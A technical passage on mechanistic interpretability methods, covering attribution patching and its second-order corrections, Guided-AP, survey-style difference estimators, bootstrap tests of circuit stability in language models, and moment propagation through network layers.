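Computing a separate path for every component takes many passes. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoided this with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which mixes the token vectors of the two prompts in five proportions and runs the network on each mixture. It averages the slopes from the five runs and multiplies the averages by the change in each component's output. Five forward and backward passes, plus the runs that save the activations, cover all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small.

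In these runs all activations change at once, and they don't necessarily follow a straight line from a to a + δ. EAP-IG therefore doesn't converge to the exact effect of a single patch, no matter how many mixtures it uses. On six tasks, its scores correlated more strongly with the exact effects than those of plain attribution patching did, with correlations above 0.8, but its errors were typically almost as large.

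EAP-IG found better circuits than plain attribution patching. Hanna and colleagues patched every connection outside a circuit and measured how much of the network's performance remained. On subject-verb agreement, plain attribution patching found no working circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections, because it missed the connection from the token vectors to the first layer of neurons, which EAP-IG ranked highly. But on IOI, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of full performance, while circuits based on exact patching soon passed 80%.

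Averaging only the slopes at the two ends did about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. This would not work for the saturated sigmoid, which is flat at both ends and gives a two-point average of −0.10.

Another version interpolates the activations themselves, one layer at a time, so the computation it needs grows with the depth of the network. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark paper, compares the two versions in 11 settings by how much performance their circuits preserve. The version that interpolates inputs, which needs less computation, scored higher in nine settings and tied in one.

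### Adding the quadratic term

Zhang and Wang correct attribution patching in the same way as the second-order delta method. Taylor's theorem splits the error of attribution patching into two parts:

exact effect − ∇M(a) · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀ[H(a + tδ) − H(a)]δ dt

The first part depends on the curvature at the start. The second depends on how the curvature changes along the way. If H changes by at most L for each unit of distance, the integral is at most L‖δ‖³ times the integral of t(1 − t), which is 1/6. The remainder is therefore no larger than L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the displacement. Zhang and Wang add the first part to the estimate:

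corrected estimate = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

We can compute the new term with a Hessian-vector product, without forming H. One backward pass gives the gradient. The dot product of the gradient with δ is a scalar, and differentiating that scalar with respect to the activation gives Hδ. A final dot product with δ gives δᵀHδ.

For the sigmoid at 6, the second derivative is −0.00245. The quadratic term is half of this times 10², or −0.123, so the corrected estimate is −0.15. This is six times larger than the first-order estimate but still far from the actual change of −0.98.

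The remedy is to divide the patch into K equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at the start of each. Each step is 1/K as long, so the bound on its remainder is 1/K³ as large. The K bounds add up to L‖δ‖³/(6K²).

| Step of the sigmoid | Second-order estimate | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | −0.010 | −0.016 |
| 4 to 2 | −0.069 | −0.101 |
| 2 to 0 | −0.370 | −0.381 |
| 0 to −2 | −0.500 | −0.381 |
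| −2 to −4 | −0.050 | −0.101 |
| Total | −1.00 | −0.98 |

The errors in individual steps partly cancel. Ten steps give −0.983, which reduces the error from 0.020 to 0.004. The guaranteed bound for five steps is 0.83, about 40 times the actual error.

Averaging the slopes at the midpoints of K equal steps also makes the error shrink like 1/K², without using curvature. For short steps, the error is about a quarter of the second-order method's, and each step takes one backward pass instead of two.

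### Error on language models

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in several language models, using the log-probability of the correct next token as the output score. They took the five heads with the largest exact effects, averaged the absolute errors of their estimates, and divided by the range of exact effects across all heads. The results for this "top-5 error" include:

| Model and task | Gradient | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Ten slopes along the patch |
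|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

On Pythia-410M's IOI prompts, correcting for curvature in a single step more than doubled the error. The activations move so far that the curvature at the start poorly represents the rest of the path. The sigmoid behaves similarly when its input goes from 2 to −4. The exact change is −0.86 and the gradient estimate is −0.63, but the curvature at 2 is so strong that the one-step estimate is −2.07. Using five steps gives −0.88.

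The gains on factual completion are small even with five steps. For these prompts, Zhang and Wang replaced the third token with a random one, which can move activations a long way, but a long path doesn't fully explain the remaining error. Estimates from second-order steps and from averaged slopes should both approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. On the Gemma task, five steps and ten slopes agree almost perfectly, yet both estimates are about 40% off. On Pythia-410M's IOI prompts, going from 10 slopes to 35 raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. The error figures alone can't show whether the score changes very abruptly between the sampled points or the calculations follow a slightly different patch from the exact measurement.

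Zhang and Wang also give a much larger figure for the benefit of one step, a reduction of 72% to 90% for attention heads. They describe this as a reduction in top-5 error, but the numbers match a separate table of median relative errors, calculated over every head on every prompt. The median fell from 5.1% to 1.3% in GPT-2 and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Most heads have small effects, so the median mainly describes those heads. The top-5 error describes the heads a researcher is most likely to report, and one step reduced it by 34% for GPT-2 on IOI and by 5% for Llama on factual completion.

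The result for factual prompts is different under a third metric, the mean absolute error over all heads. When Zhang and Wang changed the subject of a sentence from the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum instead of inserting a random token, one step reduced this error by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M.

Given the same number of backward passes, five second-order steps and ten slopes tied on seven of nine tasks, and the second-order method did better on the other two. This is roughly what we would expect from their equal rates of convergence.

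### Curvature in one neuron and in the whole network

A cheaper correction might use only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. Let z be the neuron's input, f its activation function and F the rest of the network, so that the score is F(f(z)). Its second derivative is

F″(f(z)) f′(z)² + F′(f(z)) f″(z)

The first term comes from the curvature of everything after the neuron, which f″ doesn't describe. Zhang and Wang found that the full second derivative was 2 to 66 times larger than f″ across three models, and that its correlation with f″ was only 0.04. Using ½f″(z)δ² as the correction produced errors of more than 750%, worse than making no correction. That formula also omits the factor F′, so part of its error comes from incorrect scaling.

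Their objection that AtP* and GIM leave most of the error uncorrected is based on a comparison on Pythia-410M. The relative error for neuron inputs was 35.2% with attribution patching, 33.8% with AtP*, 31.4% with GIM and 11.7% after one second-order step.

But the median relative error was 35.2% when they patched the inputs of neurons and only 4.3% when they patched the outputs. Replacing a neuron's input has exactly the same effect as replacing its output with the corresponding value, so the extra error must come from treating the activation function as a straight line. A researcher can avoid it with almost no extra computation by calculating the neuron's new output exactly and applying the gradient from there on. One second-order step improved the estimates for neuron outputs by only 7%.

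### Flagging unreliable estimates

The quadratic term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score,

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M(a) · δ|

which is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. A higher score means a less reliable estimate. If the remainder is small, R is close to the relative error.

They tested 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, flagging every component with R above 0.3 and checking which estimates were wrong by more than 50%. The flag had a recall of 89% and a precision of 36%, and it marked 40% of the components. Out of 1,000 components, it would flag 400, of which 144 would have large errors, and it would miss another 18 with large errors. R separated good estimates from bad ones much better when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest displacements or the smallest effects.

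The sigmoid shows how the flag can miss an error. Its curvature at 0 is zero, so R is 0 for a patch from 0 to 6, although the gradient estimate is three times the true change. For the patch from 6 to −4, R is 5, which correctly indicates a large error but is far too low, since the true error is 39 times the estimate.

One IOI head in GPT-2 is an example of the intended use. Its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The head's score was 1.32, well above the threshold. One second-order step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

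Zhang and Wang suggest computing the score for every component and correcting only those it flags. But the score contains δᵀHδ, which already gives the one-step correction, so that correction can be added to every component with almost no extra computation. The flag is more useful for choosing which components to correct with several steps or patch exactly.

### The price of an exact patch

A second-order correction is worth making only if it costs less than an exact patch. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, as before, treating one component separately costs:

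| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One second-order step | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Five second-order steps | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Ten slopes along the patch | 10 | 10 | 30 |

In practice the gap can be wider, because exact patches are easy to run in batches. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 exact patches in 14 seconds and 400 Hessian-vector products in 52 seconds on Qwen3-8B, so each product took about as long as 15 exact patches.

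Zhang and Wang reject separate paths for each head in large models because computing ten slopes per head would take about 25 GPU-days per task. They report that one second-order step takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. By the count in the table, patching the same heads exactly would take about 20 GPU-hours, a thirtieth of the time for separate paths, and would leave no error to correct.

A derivative method can therefore save computation only if one calculation covers many components. Attribution patching and EAP-IG both do this. Zhang and Wang also describe a version of their correction that uses one Hessian-vector product for all components. It took 2.2 seconds per prompt on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. But a shared product also includes the interactions between components, as explained below.

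### Learning from a few exact patches

An exact patch reveals the error of the gradient estimate for that component, and other components may have similar errors. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed Guided-AP, which uses this to improve estimates for components that nobody has patched. For one prompt pair and one layer of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons, the procedure is:

1. Compute the attribution patching estimates, sort the neurons by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
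2. Draw eight neurons at random from each group, patch these 64 exactly, and find the median of their errors.
3. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates exactly.
4. Add the median error to the estimate for every neuron that remains.

The median works better than the mean because a few neurons have very large errors. Suppose five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.90. Adding their mean, about 0.20, to every estimate would make most estimates worse. The median, 0.02, is about right for a typical neuron, and step 3 is meant to catch the exceptions. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

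Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with a simpler strategy that uses the same running time to compute exact patches for the largest estimates and leaves the rest unchanged. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced the mean absolute error over all neurons in a layer by 17% for IOI, 20% for subject-verb agreement and 26% for factual completion. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

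The shift has to be calculated from a random sample, because neurons with large estimates have different errors from ordinary ones. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the neurons with the largest estimates, the error on Gemma's IOI prompts was 93% higher than with no shift.

They also ran the derivative methods on Gemma-2-9B. Error here means the total absolute error in a layer divided by the total absolute effect, and times are in seconds per layer.

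| Method | IOI error | IOI time | Factual error | Factual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| One second-order step | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five second-order steps | 1.31% | 169 | 1.76% | 169 |
| Eight slopes along each patch | 1.31% | 147 | 1.76% | 147 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
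| Exact patches of every neuron | 0 | 125 | 0 | 53 |

The derivative methods corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. Most of the remaining error comes from the other 14,080, so the comparison is a poor measure of each correction's accuracy. The running times are more informative, since applying five second-order steps to 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly.

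Plain attribution patching was already accurate to within 2% on this measure, so Guided-AP improves estimates that were good on average. Both Guided-AP and the simpler strategy of patching the largest estimates identified the ten largest effects almost perfectly. The faster method depends on the accuracy a researcher wants. To reach a 1% error on the IOI prompts, the simpler strategy took 16.4 seconds per layer, while Guided-AP took 2.1. For subject-verb agreement, the simpler strategy took 0.4 seconds and Guided-AP took 1.3.

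### Correcting averages over many prompts

Errors in a component's estimated effect tend to recur across prompts, so exact measurements on earlier prompts can correct its average estimate on later ones. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches of attention heads on 50 prompts per task, choosing the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt. They averaged the errors for each head and added the result to that head's average gradient estimate on 100 new prompts, where they patched nothing.

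On factual completion, this reduced the mean absolute error of the average effects by 75% for Qwen3-8B and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B. Only 13% to 18% of the heads received any exact patches, and the others kept their original estimates. Using the 1,600 measured effects as averages, without the gradient estimates, gave errors 6 to 15 times larger.

On IOI, the same correction made the average effects of Qwen2.5-7B's heads 52% less accurate, probably because of how the researchers chose what to measure. Suppose a head is active on a fifth of the prompts, where the error in its estimated effect is 0.30, and the error is −0.05 on the rest. The average error is 0.02. If researchers patch the head only when its estimate is large, they measure only the errors of 0.30, and correcting the average by that amount leaves it wrong by 0.28. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error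 and is less than twice as large.

An alternative correction estimated the curvature for every head on all 50 prompts, so this kind of selection couldn't affect it. It improved the IOI averages for Qwen2.5-7B by about 8%. On factual completion, it reduced the error by 46%, less than the exact measurements did, because curvature at the start accounts for only part of the error.

Learning the correction also takes time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that where the correction helped, it took about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for that time. For an analysis of 100 prompts, spending the same time on exact patches gave better results on every task.

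### Difference estimators in surveys

Survey statisticians have long combined a cheap measurement of everything with an expensive measurement of a few things. In a two-phase design, they collect the cheap measurement for a large sample and the expensive one for a random part of it. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, describes the standard way to combine them, which Cassel and colleagues published in 1976. If Ŷ is the cheap value, Y the expensive one, N the number of units and n the number measured properly, the difference estimator of the average is

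(average of Ŷ over all N) + (average of Y − Ŷ over the n)

The second term estimates the average error of the cheap values and removes it. If the n units are a random sample, the result is unbiased however poor the cheap values are. Its variance is

(1 − n/N) × S²/n

where S² is the variance of the errors Y − Ŷ. Good cheap values have errors that vary little, so a small n is enough.

In patching, Y could be the exact effect of one head on a prompt and Ŷ its gradient estimate. Suppose the exact effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, while the errors in the gradient estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2. With gradient estimates for 10,000 prompts and exact patches on 100 of them, the estimated average effect has a standard error of about 0.02. Reaching the same standard error with exact patches alone would take about 2,000 of the 10,000 prompts. Combining the two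 also removes any error that is the same on every prompt.

A refinement first multiplies the approximate values by a fitted slope. If gradient estimates tend to be twice the exact effects, the slope will be about one half, and if they don't predict the exact effects, it will be close to zero. Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same formulas under another name. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses a model's predictions as the approximate values and human labels as the exact ones, and notes that its estimate of a mean is the difference estimator. If the predictor was trained on some of the same labels, the estimator's two terms are no longer independent, a problem that *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) studies. Gradient estimates avoid this problem because they are not fitted to exact patches.

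Guided-AP's correction for averages has the same form as the difference estimator, but the method doesn't choose its exact measurements at random, so it loses the guarantee against bias. The IOI result for Qwen2.5-7B shows the harm this can do. Choosing prompts at random would restore the guarantee for every head a researcher measured, but it would use many patches on heads with almost no effect. Survey statisticians often handle this kind of problem by sampling some groups more heavily than others and weighting the results to compensate.

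The version for a single prompt is instead meant to make each neuron's estimate more accurate, so it uses a median, which minimises the total absolute error but doesn't give an unbiased total.

Shifting every estimate by the same amount also can't correct comparisons between them. Mozer gives the example of a trial where a language model marks essays from a treated and an untreated group. If researchers estimate one average error for both groups and subtract it from each group's average mark, the difference between the groups doesn't change. Any gap between the two groups' average errors remains in that difference, and marking more essays by hand doesn't reduce it. Similarly, Guided-AP's shift doesn't change the estimated difference between two unmeasured neurons. To compare two kinds of component, a researcher would need a separate random sample and correction for each.

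### Interactions between patches

All these corrections are meant to find the effect of patching one component while the rest of the network starts from the same prompt. These separate effects don't always add up to the effect of patching several components together. Suppose a score is the product xy, with x and y both equal to 1, and one patch sets x to 0 while another sets y to 0. Either patch alone lowers the score by 1, and so do both together, although the separate effects add up to 2.

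For patches δ₁ and δ₂, the second-order expansion of the joint effect is

∇₁M · δ₁ + ∇₂M · δ₂ + ½ δ₁ᵀH₁₁δ₁ + ½ δ₂ᵀH₂₂δ₂ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂

Correcting each component separately adds the terms with H₁₁ and H₂₂ but not the cross term with H₁₂. In the product example, H₁₁ and H₂₂ are zero, so both reliability scores are zero and the estimate for each component alone is exact. Adding the missing cross term, (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 1, changes the total from −2 to the correct −1.

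A Hessian-vector product for all components at once includes these cross-terms, but divides them among the components. In the example, it would change each estimate from −1 to −0.5. The new estimates add up to the correct joint effect, but each is half the effect of its own patch. To recover the separate terms, one can give every displacement a random sign and average over many draws, so that the interactions tend to cancel. Zhang and colleagues used such draws for their curvature-based correction, but the noise from interactions grew quickly with the number of heads. For all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, the noise was typically 77 times as large as the term they wanted. Reducing it to the size of that term would take about 6,000 draws per prompt, more than the number of exact patches needed to measure every head.

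The cross-terms matter in real circuits. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, some heads copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads take over if the first heads stop working. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that interactions give the backup heads small effects when researchers patch them one at a time. A more accurate estimate of a backup head's individual effect would still be small.

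Interactions with the rest of the network also affect single patches. A researcher can put a head's activation from the second prompt into a run on the first, or do the reverse. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the two effects differ by δᵀH̄δ_B, where δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the head and H̄ is an average of second derivatives. When the two IOI prompts differed only by swapped names, the rankings of GPT-2 Small's heads from the two directions had a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.51 with less similar prompts and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Both sets of measurements are exact, so correcting the gradient can't remove the disagreement.

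For larger groups, the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more components. Four heads have 11 such subsets, and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million. Zhang and Wang say that measuring all the pairwise terms for n components would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products. But in principle n products are enough, because the product for one component contains its second-order interaction with every other. For GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, 144 products would cover all 10,296 pairs, but they would leave out interactions of three or more heads and the higher-order part of each pair's interaction.

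Kadu and colleagues calculated how much single patches can miss in an idealised case. A cubic polynomial in two variables has ten coefficients, and three of them (30%) belong to terms that contain both variables: xy, x²y and xy². Patching one variable while the other stays at zero gives no information about those three. With five variables, 40 of the 56 coefficients (71%) belong to terms with more than one variable. Kadu and colleagues propose running the combined interventions directly to test whether a head's effect carries over.

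## Resampling prompts to test whether circuits are stable

A researcher who reports a circuit for a task usually means it to hold for all prompts for that task, but finds it using a sample of perhaps a hundred. A natural check is to bootstrap the prompts. This measures the error from effects varying between prompts, but can't detect a bias that the gradient estimates share across prompts.

### A narrow interval around the wrong value

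Suppose patching a component changes the output score by 1.0 on average. Attribution patching underestimates the effect, perhaps because an attention weight is saturated, and its estimates on 100 prompts average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of that average is 0.5/√100, or 0.05, so the 95% bootstrap interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.4, and the true effect is 14 standard errors above the average.

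With 10,000 prompts, the interval would shrink to between 0.29 and 0.31. That interval is valid for the average gradient estimate, but resampling cannot reveal the gap of 0.7 between this average and the average exact effect, because every replication averages the same biased estimates. Exact patches on 25 random prompts would measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1, if the errors of the estimates also have a standard deviation of 0.5.

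### How much effects vary between prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 Small on each prompt and compared it with the gradient estimate. They used two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than (completing a span of years with a later year). The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean) was often near 0.5 for the exact effects and above 1 for the gradient estimates. They conclude that the gradient adds a lot of noise to the real variation.

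However, bias can raise the coefficient even when noise doesn't increase. If the exact effects in the example above have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, their coefficient is 0.5. The gradient estimates have the same standard deviation, but their mean of 0.3 raises the coefficient to 1.7, so the whole increase comes from bias. In the measurements by Méloux and colleagues, the gradient estimates generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects, but their mean was smaller by a larger factor.

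These figures also describe single prompts. With a coefficient of variation of 1, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10%, which is enough to tell a strong connection from a weak one but not to rank two similar ones. If two connections have true averages of 1.00 and 0.95 and vary independently, the weaker one has the higher sample average about 36% of the time. A circuit with room for only one of them will therefore often change when the prompts are resampled.

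### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of prompts for each model and task and reran EAP-IG on each sample to see how much the circuits changed. They also ran it on newly generated prompt sets and on paraphrased prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. For example, two circuits of 20 connections each that share 15 have an overlap of 15/25, or 0.60.

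| Model and task | Bootstrap | New prompt sets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 Small, subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
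| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject-verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
| Average of all settings run | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Average of the first five | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. The only setting that passes is GPT-2 Small on subject-verb agreement, where the circuit is a single connection. Circuits can also overlap heavily and still fail to reproduce the full model's answers. On new prompt sets, the agreement circuits for Llama-3.2-1B had an overlap of 0.80 but gave a different answer from the full model on 77% of prompts.

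This error rate averaged 44% under the bootstrap, 30% on new prompt sets and 15% on paraphrases, which Méloux and colleagues took as a sign that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data. But the circuits they found on the original prompts, without resampling, had error rates within 2 percentage points of the bootstrap circuits' rates in every setting. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the rate was 65% without resampling, 66% with it and 15% on new prompt sets. The bootstrap and new-prompt experiments must therefore differ in something besides resampling, perhaps the number of prompts or the size of the circuits, and that difference may have affected the overlaps too.

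Changing the method's settings also changed the circuits. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, varying the gradient method, the way of averaging over prompts and the replacement activations. On Greater-Than, one version found 10 connections, only three of which were in the 28-connection circuit they treated as typical. On IOI, the lowest overlap with the typical circuit was 0.07. However, five of the seven IOI circuits had the same 69% error rate, and these five had only 3 to 12 connections each. That could happen if such small circuits reproduce hardly any of the model's computation. If so, their disagreement is weak evidence about how the model does the task.

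### Why the bootstrap can misjudge overlap

Choosing the highest-scoring connections is a non-smooth step because a tiny change in one average can swap two of them. As with the larger of two means, bootstrap theory gives no guarantee when the true averages are tied. Suppose two connections compete for the last place in a circuit. If their true averages are equal, circuits from two fresh prompt sets disagree about which to include half the time, but circuits from two resamples of one set disagree only a third of the time on average. If the true averages differ by two standard errors of the difference, fresh sets disagree about 4% of the time and resamples about 11%. The bootstrap therefore overstates stability at a tie and understates it at a moderate gap. This understatement may explain part of the difference between 0.43 and 0.75 in the table.

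In *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, Hall and Miller (2009) studied the same difficulty in rankings of institutions and genes. They showed that when the intervals for ranks are very long, the ordinary bootstrap gets the order of magnitude of their length right but not the constant multiplying it. The m out of n bootstrap corrects the constant.

Each resample also repeats some prompts and omits others. This isn't a problem when estimating the standard error of an average, but it matters if a connection is in the circuit because of one unusual prompt. That prompt is missing from 37% of resamples and appears at least twice in 26%.

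Overlap also depends on circuit size. Swapping one connection out of seven lowers it to 0.75, below the proposed threshold, while swapping one out of 100 lowers it to 0.98. Two random circuits that each contain half of a network's connections have an overlap of about 0.33, compared with 0.005 if each contains 1%.

Some of the instability is ordinary sampling error, which more data can reduce. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that in vision transformers, the overlap between repeated runs rose steadily as the dataset grew.

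### Different connections, same behaviour

Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits did the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of tokens, then the start of it again, and must predict the next token. They varied how common the tokens were, made three fresh prompt sets for each of five conditions, and ran ACDC on every set in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

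Circuits from the same condition had an average overlap of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. Random circuits of the same size in the largest model would overlap by about 0.014, so ACDC was finding much the same region each time, but no model's average reached 0.8. Yet each circuit performed about as well on other prompt sets from its condition as on its own, with accuracy between 0.990 and 1.017 times as high.

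Bayat Makou and colleagues then sorted the connections by how many of the five conditions they appeared in. Those found in all five achieved between 14% and 71% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding those found in three or four closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model but the smallest. Connections found in only one condition achieved nothing by themselves. When added to the connections common to all conditions, they improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they were found in.

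To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The tests detected this difference. On the copying task, they could miss an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Equal accuracy alone doesn't prove that two circuits compute an answer the same way, but Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that activations from different conditions were interchangeable.

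Low overlap between runs therefore shows that a single run's list of connections isn't unique, but not that the model has several mechanisms. When overlap is high, the list is reproducible but may still be wrong, because a gradient estimate that misses the same saturated connection on every prompt will leave it out of every circuit.

### Testing a fixed circuit

Once a researcher has settled on a circuit, its average performance on new prompts is an ordinary average, and the usual bootstrap interval works well for it. The prompts must not be the ones used to choose the circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three strict tests for a fixed circuit:

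- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** after removing the circuit, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing.

Two hand-built circuits passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained models, the one for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect. Both circuits were still significantly more faithful to the model than random circuits containing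 90% of the model's connections.

A circuit passes the first two tests unless there is enough evidence against it, so it can pass just because the researcher tried too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

### Keeping the connections that most resamples agree on

Resampling can also help to choose a circuit. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) addressed unstable lists of selected variables by repeating the selection on many subsamples, and proved limits on some rates of false discoveries. *CIRCUS* (2026) adapts this idea to circuits and scores each connection by how many pruning settings keep it. Those limits don't carry over, because the pruning settings are a fixed list instead of random draws.

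Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used the bootstrap to discard connections whose effect had an uncertain sign. In GPT-2 on IOI, 9.1% of connections had both positive and negative scores across ten samples. The researchers kept a connection if the interval

average score ± 1.96 × σ/√τ

lay entirely on one side of a threshold, where σ is the standard deviation of the bootstrap averages and τ is the number of resamples. But σ is already the standard error. Dividing it by √τ gives the error from using a limited number of resamples, so the interval narrows as the computer draws more of them, even with no new prompts. In the example at the start of this section, ten resamples would give 0.27 to 0.33 instead of 0.2 to 0.4. The filter was still useful in practice. In all six validation settings it improved the benchmark's measure of how much performance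 the circuits preserve, although in four of them it worsened the measure of how closely circuits match the full model.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against changes to the prompt set. They delete each prompt with probability p, find a circuit from what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit if they can be confident that its true share of the votes is above a threshold τ, such as 95%. If r prompts change, none of them survives the deletion in a fraction pʳ of subsamples, and those votes stay the same. The component's share can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, and it keeps a majority as long as

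pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

With p = 0.99 and τ = 0.95, this allows 59 changes. Anani and colleagues say the certified circuit itself would stay the same, but their proof shows only that each component's majority decision would. A component whose share fell from 96% to 52% would keep its majority but no longer meet the threshold for inclusion.

The language experiments used 100 prompts. With p = 0.99, a subsample contains one prompt on average and more than a third of subsamples are empty, so the guarantee is about what the method finds from almost no data. Even so, the resulting circuits in GPT-2 Small matched the 100% accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits on three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer connections.

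### What resampling costs

EAP-IG scores each connection on each prompt separately, then averages the scores across prompts. A researcher who stores the scores can recompute the averages for any resample without running the network again. Doing this for 100 resamples of 100 prompts, across the 32,491 connections of GPT-2 Small, takes about 325 million multiplications, which is less arithmetic than one forward pass on a 20-token prompt. When Anani and colleagues timed both approaches on an image classifier, finding one circuit took 1 second, rerunning the method for 1,000 subsamples took 1,007 seconds, and reusing stored scores took 2.4 seconds.

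This shortcut doesn't work for ACDC, because whether it removes a connection depends on all the prompts and on the connections it has already removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours for their 75 circuits, or roughly 10 per circuit, so 100 bootstrap samples for a single circuit would take about 1,000 GPU-hours.

Exact effects take much more computation to measure than to resample. Méloux and colleagues count two forward passes per connection and prompt, so measuring every connection in GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts takes about 6.5 million passes. Bootstrapping the stored results then takes no more computation than bootstrapping gradient estimates, and the intervals avoid the bias in those estimates.

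## Cumulants and tilted sampling for network outputs, 1999 to 2026

A patch on one prompt moves an activation by one fixed vector, so there is no distribution for Edgeworth's series or a saddlepoint approximation to correct. But activations vary over many inputs, and their means, covariances and skewness matter to a researcher who wants a network's average output or the probability of a rare one. Running the network on random inputs can measure both, but slowly. An output with a one-in-a-million probability will be missing from 99% of samples of 10,000 inputs. The alternatives are to calculate the distribution of the activations layer by layer, or to sample from a different distribution in which the rare output is common.

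### Means and covariances, layer by layer

In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and then applies an activation function to each result separately. If the inputs have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, the products have mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ exactly. The mean and covariance are harder to calculate after the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The delta method uses the function's slope at the mean, but the ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope is undefined.

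In 1999 Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton gave exact formulas for several activation functions with normally distributed inputs. If a ReLU's input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

For a standard normal input, a ReLU's output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. A linear approximation at the kink would give a variance of 0 or 1, depending on which side's slope is used. Inputs to later layers are only approximately normal, but each is a weighted sum of many activations, which tends to make the normal approximation reasonable.

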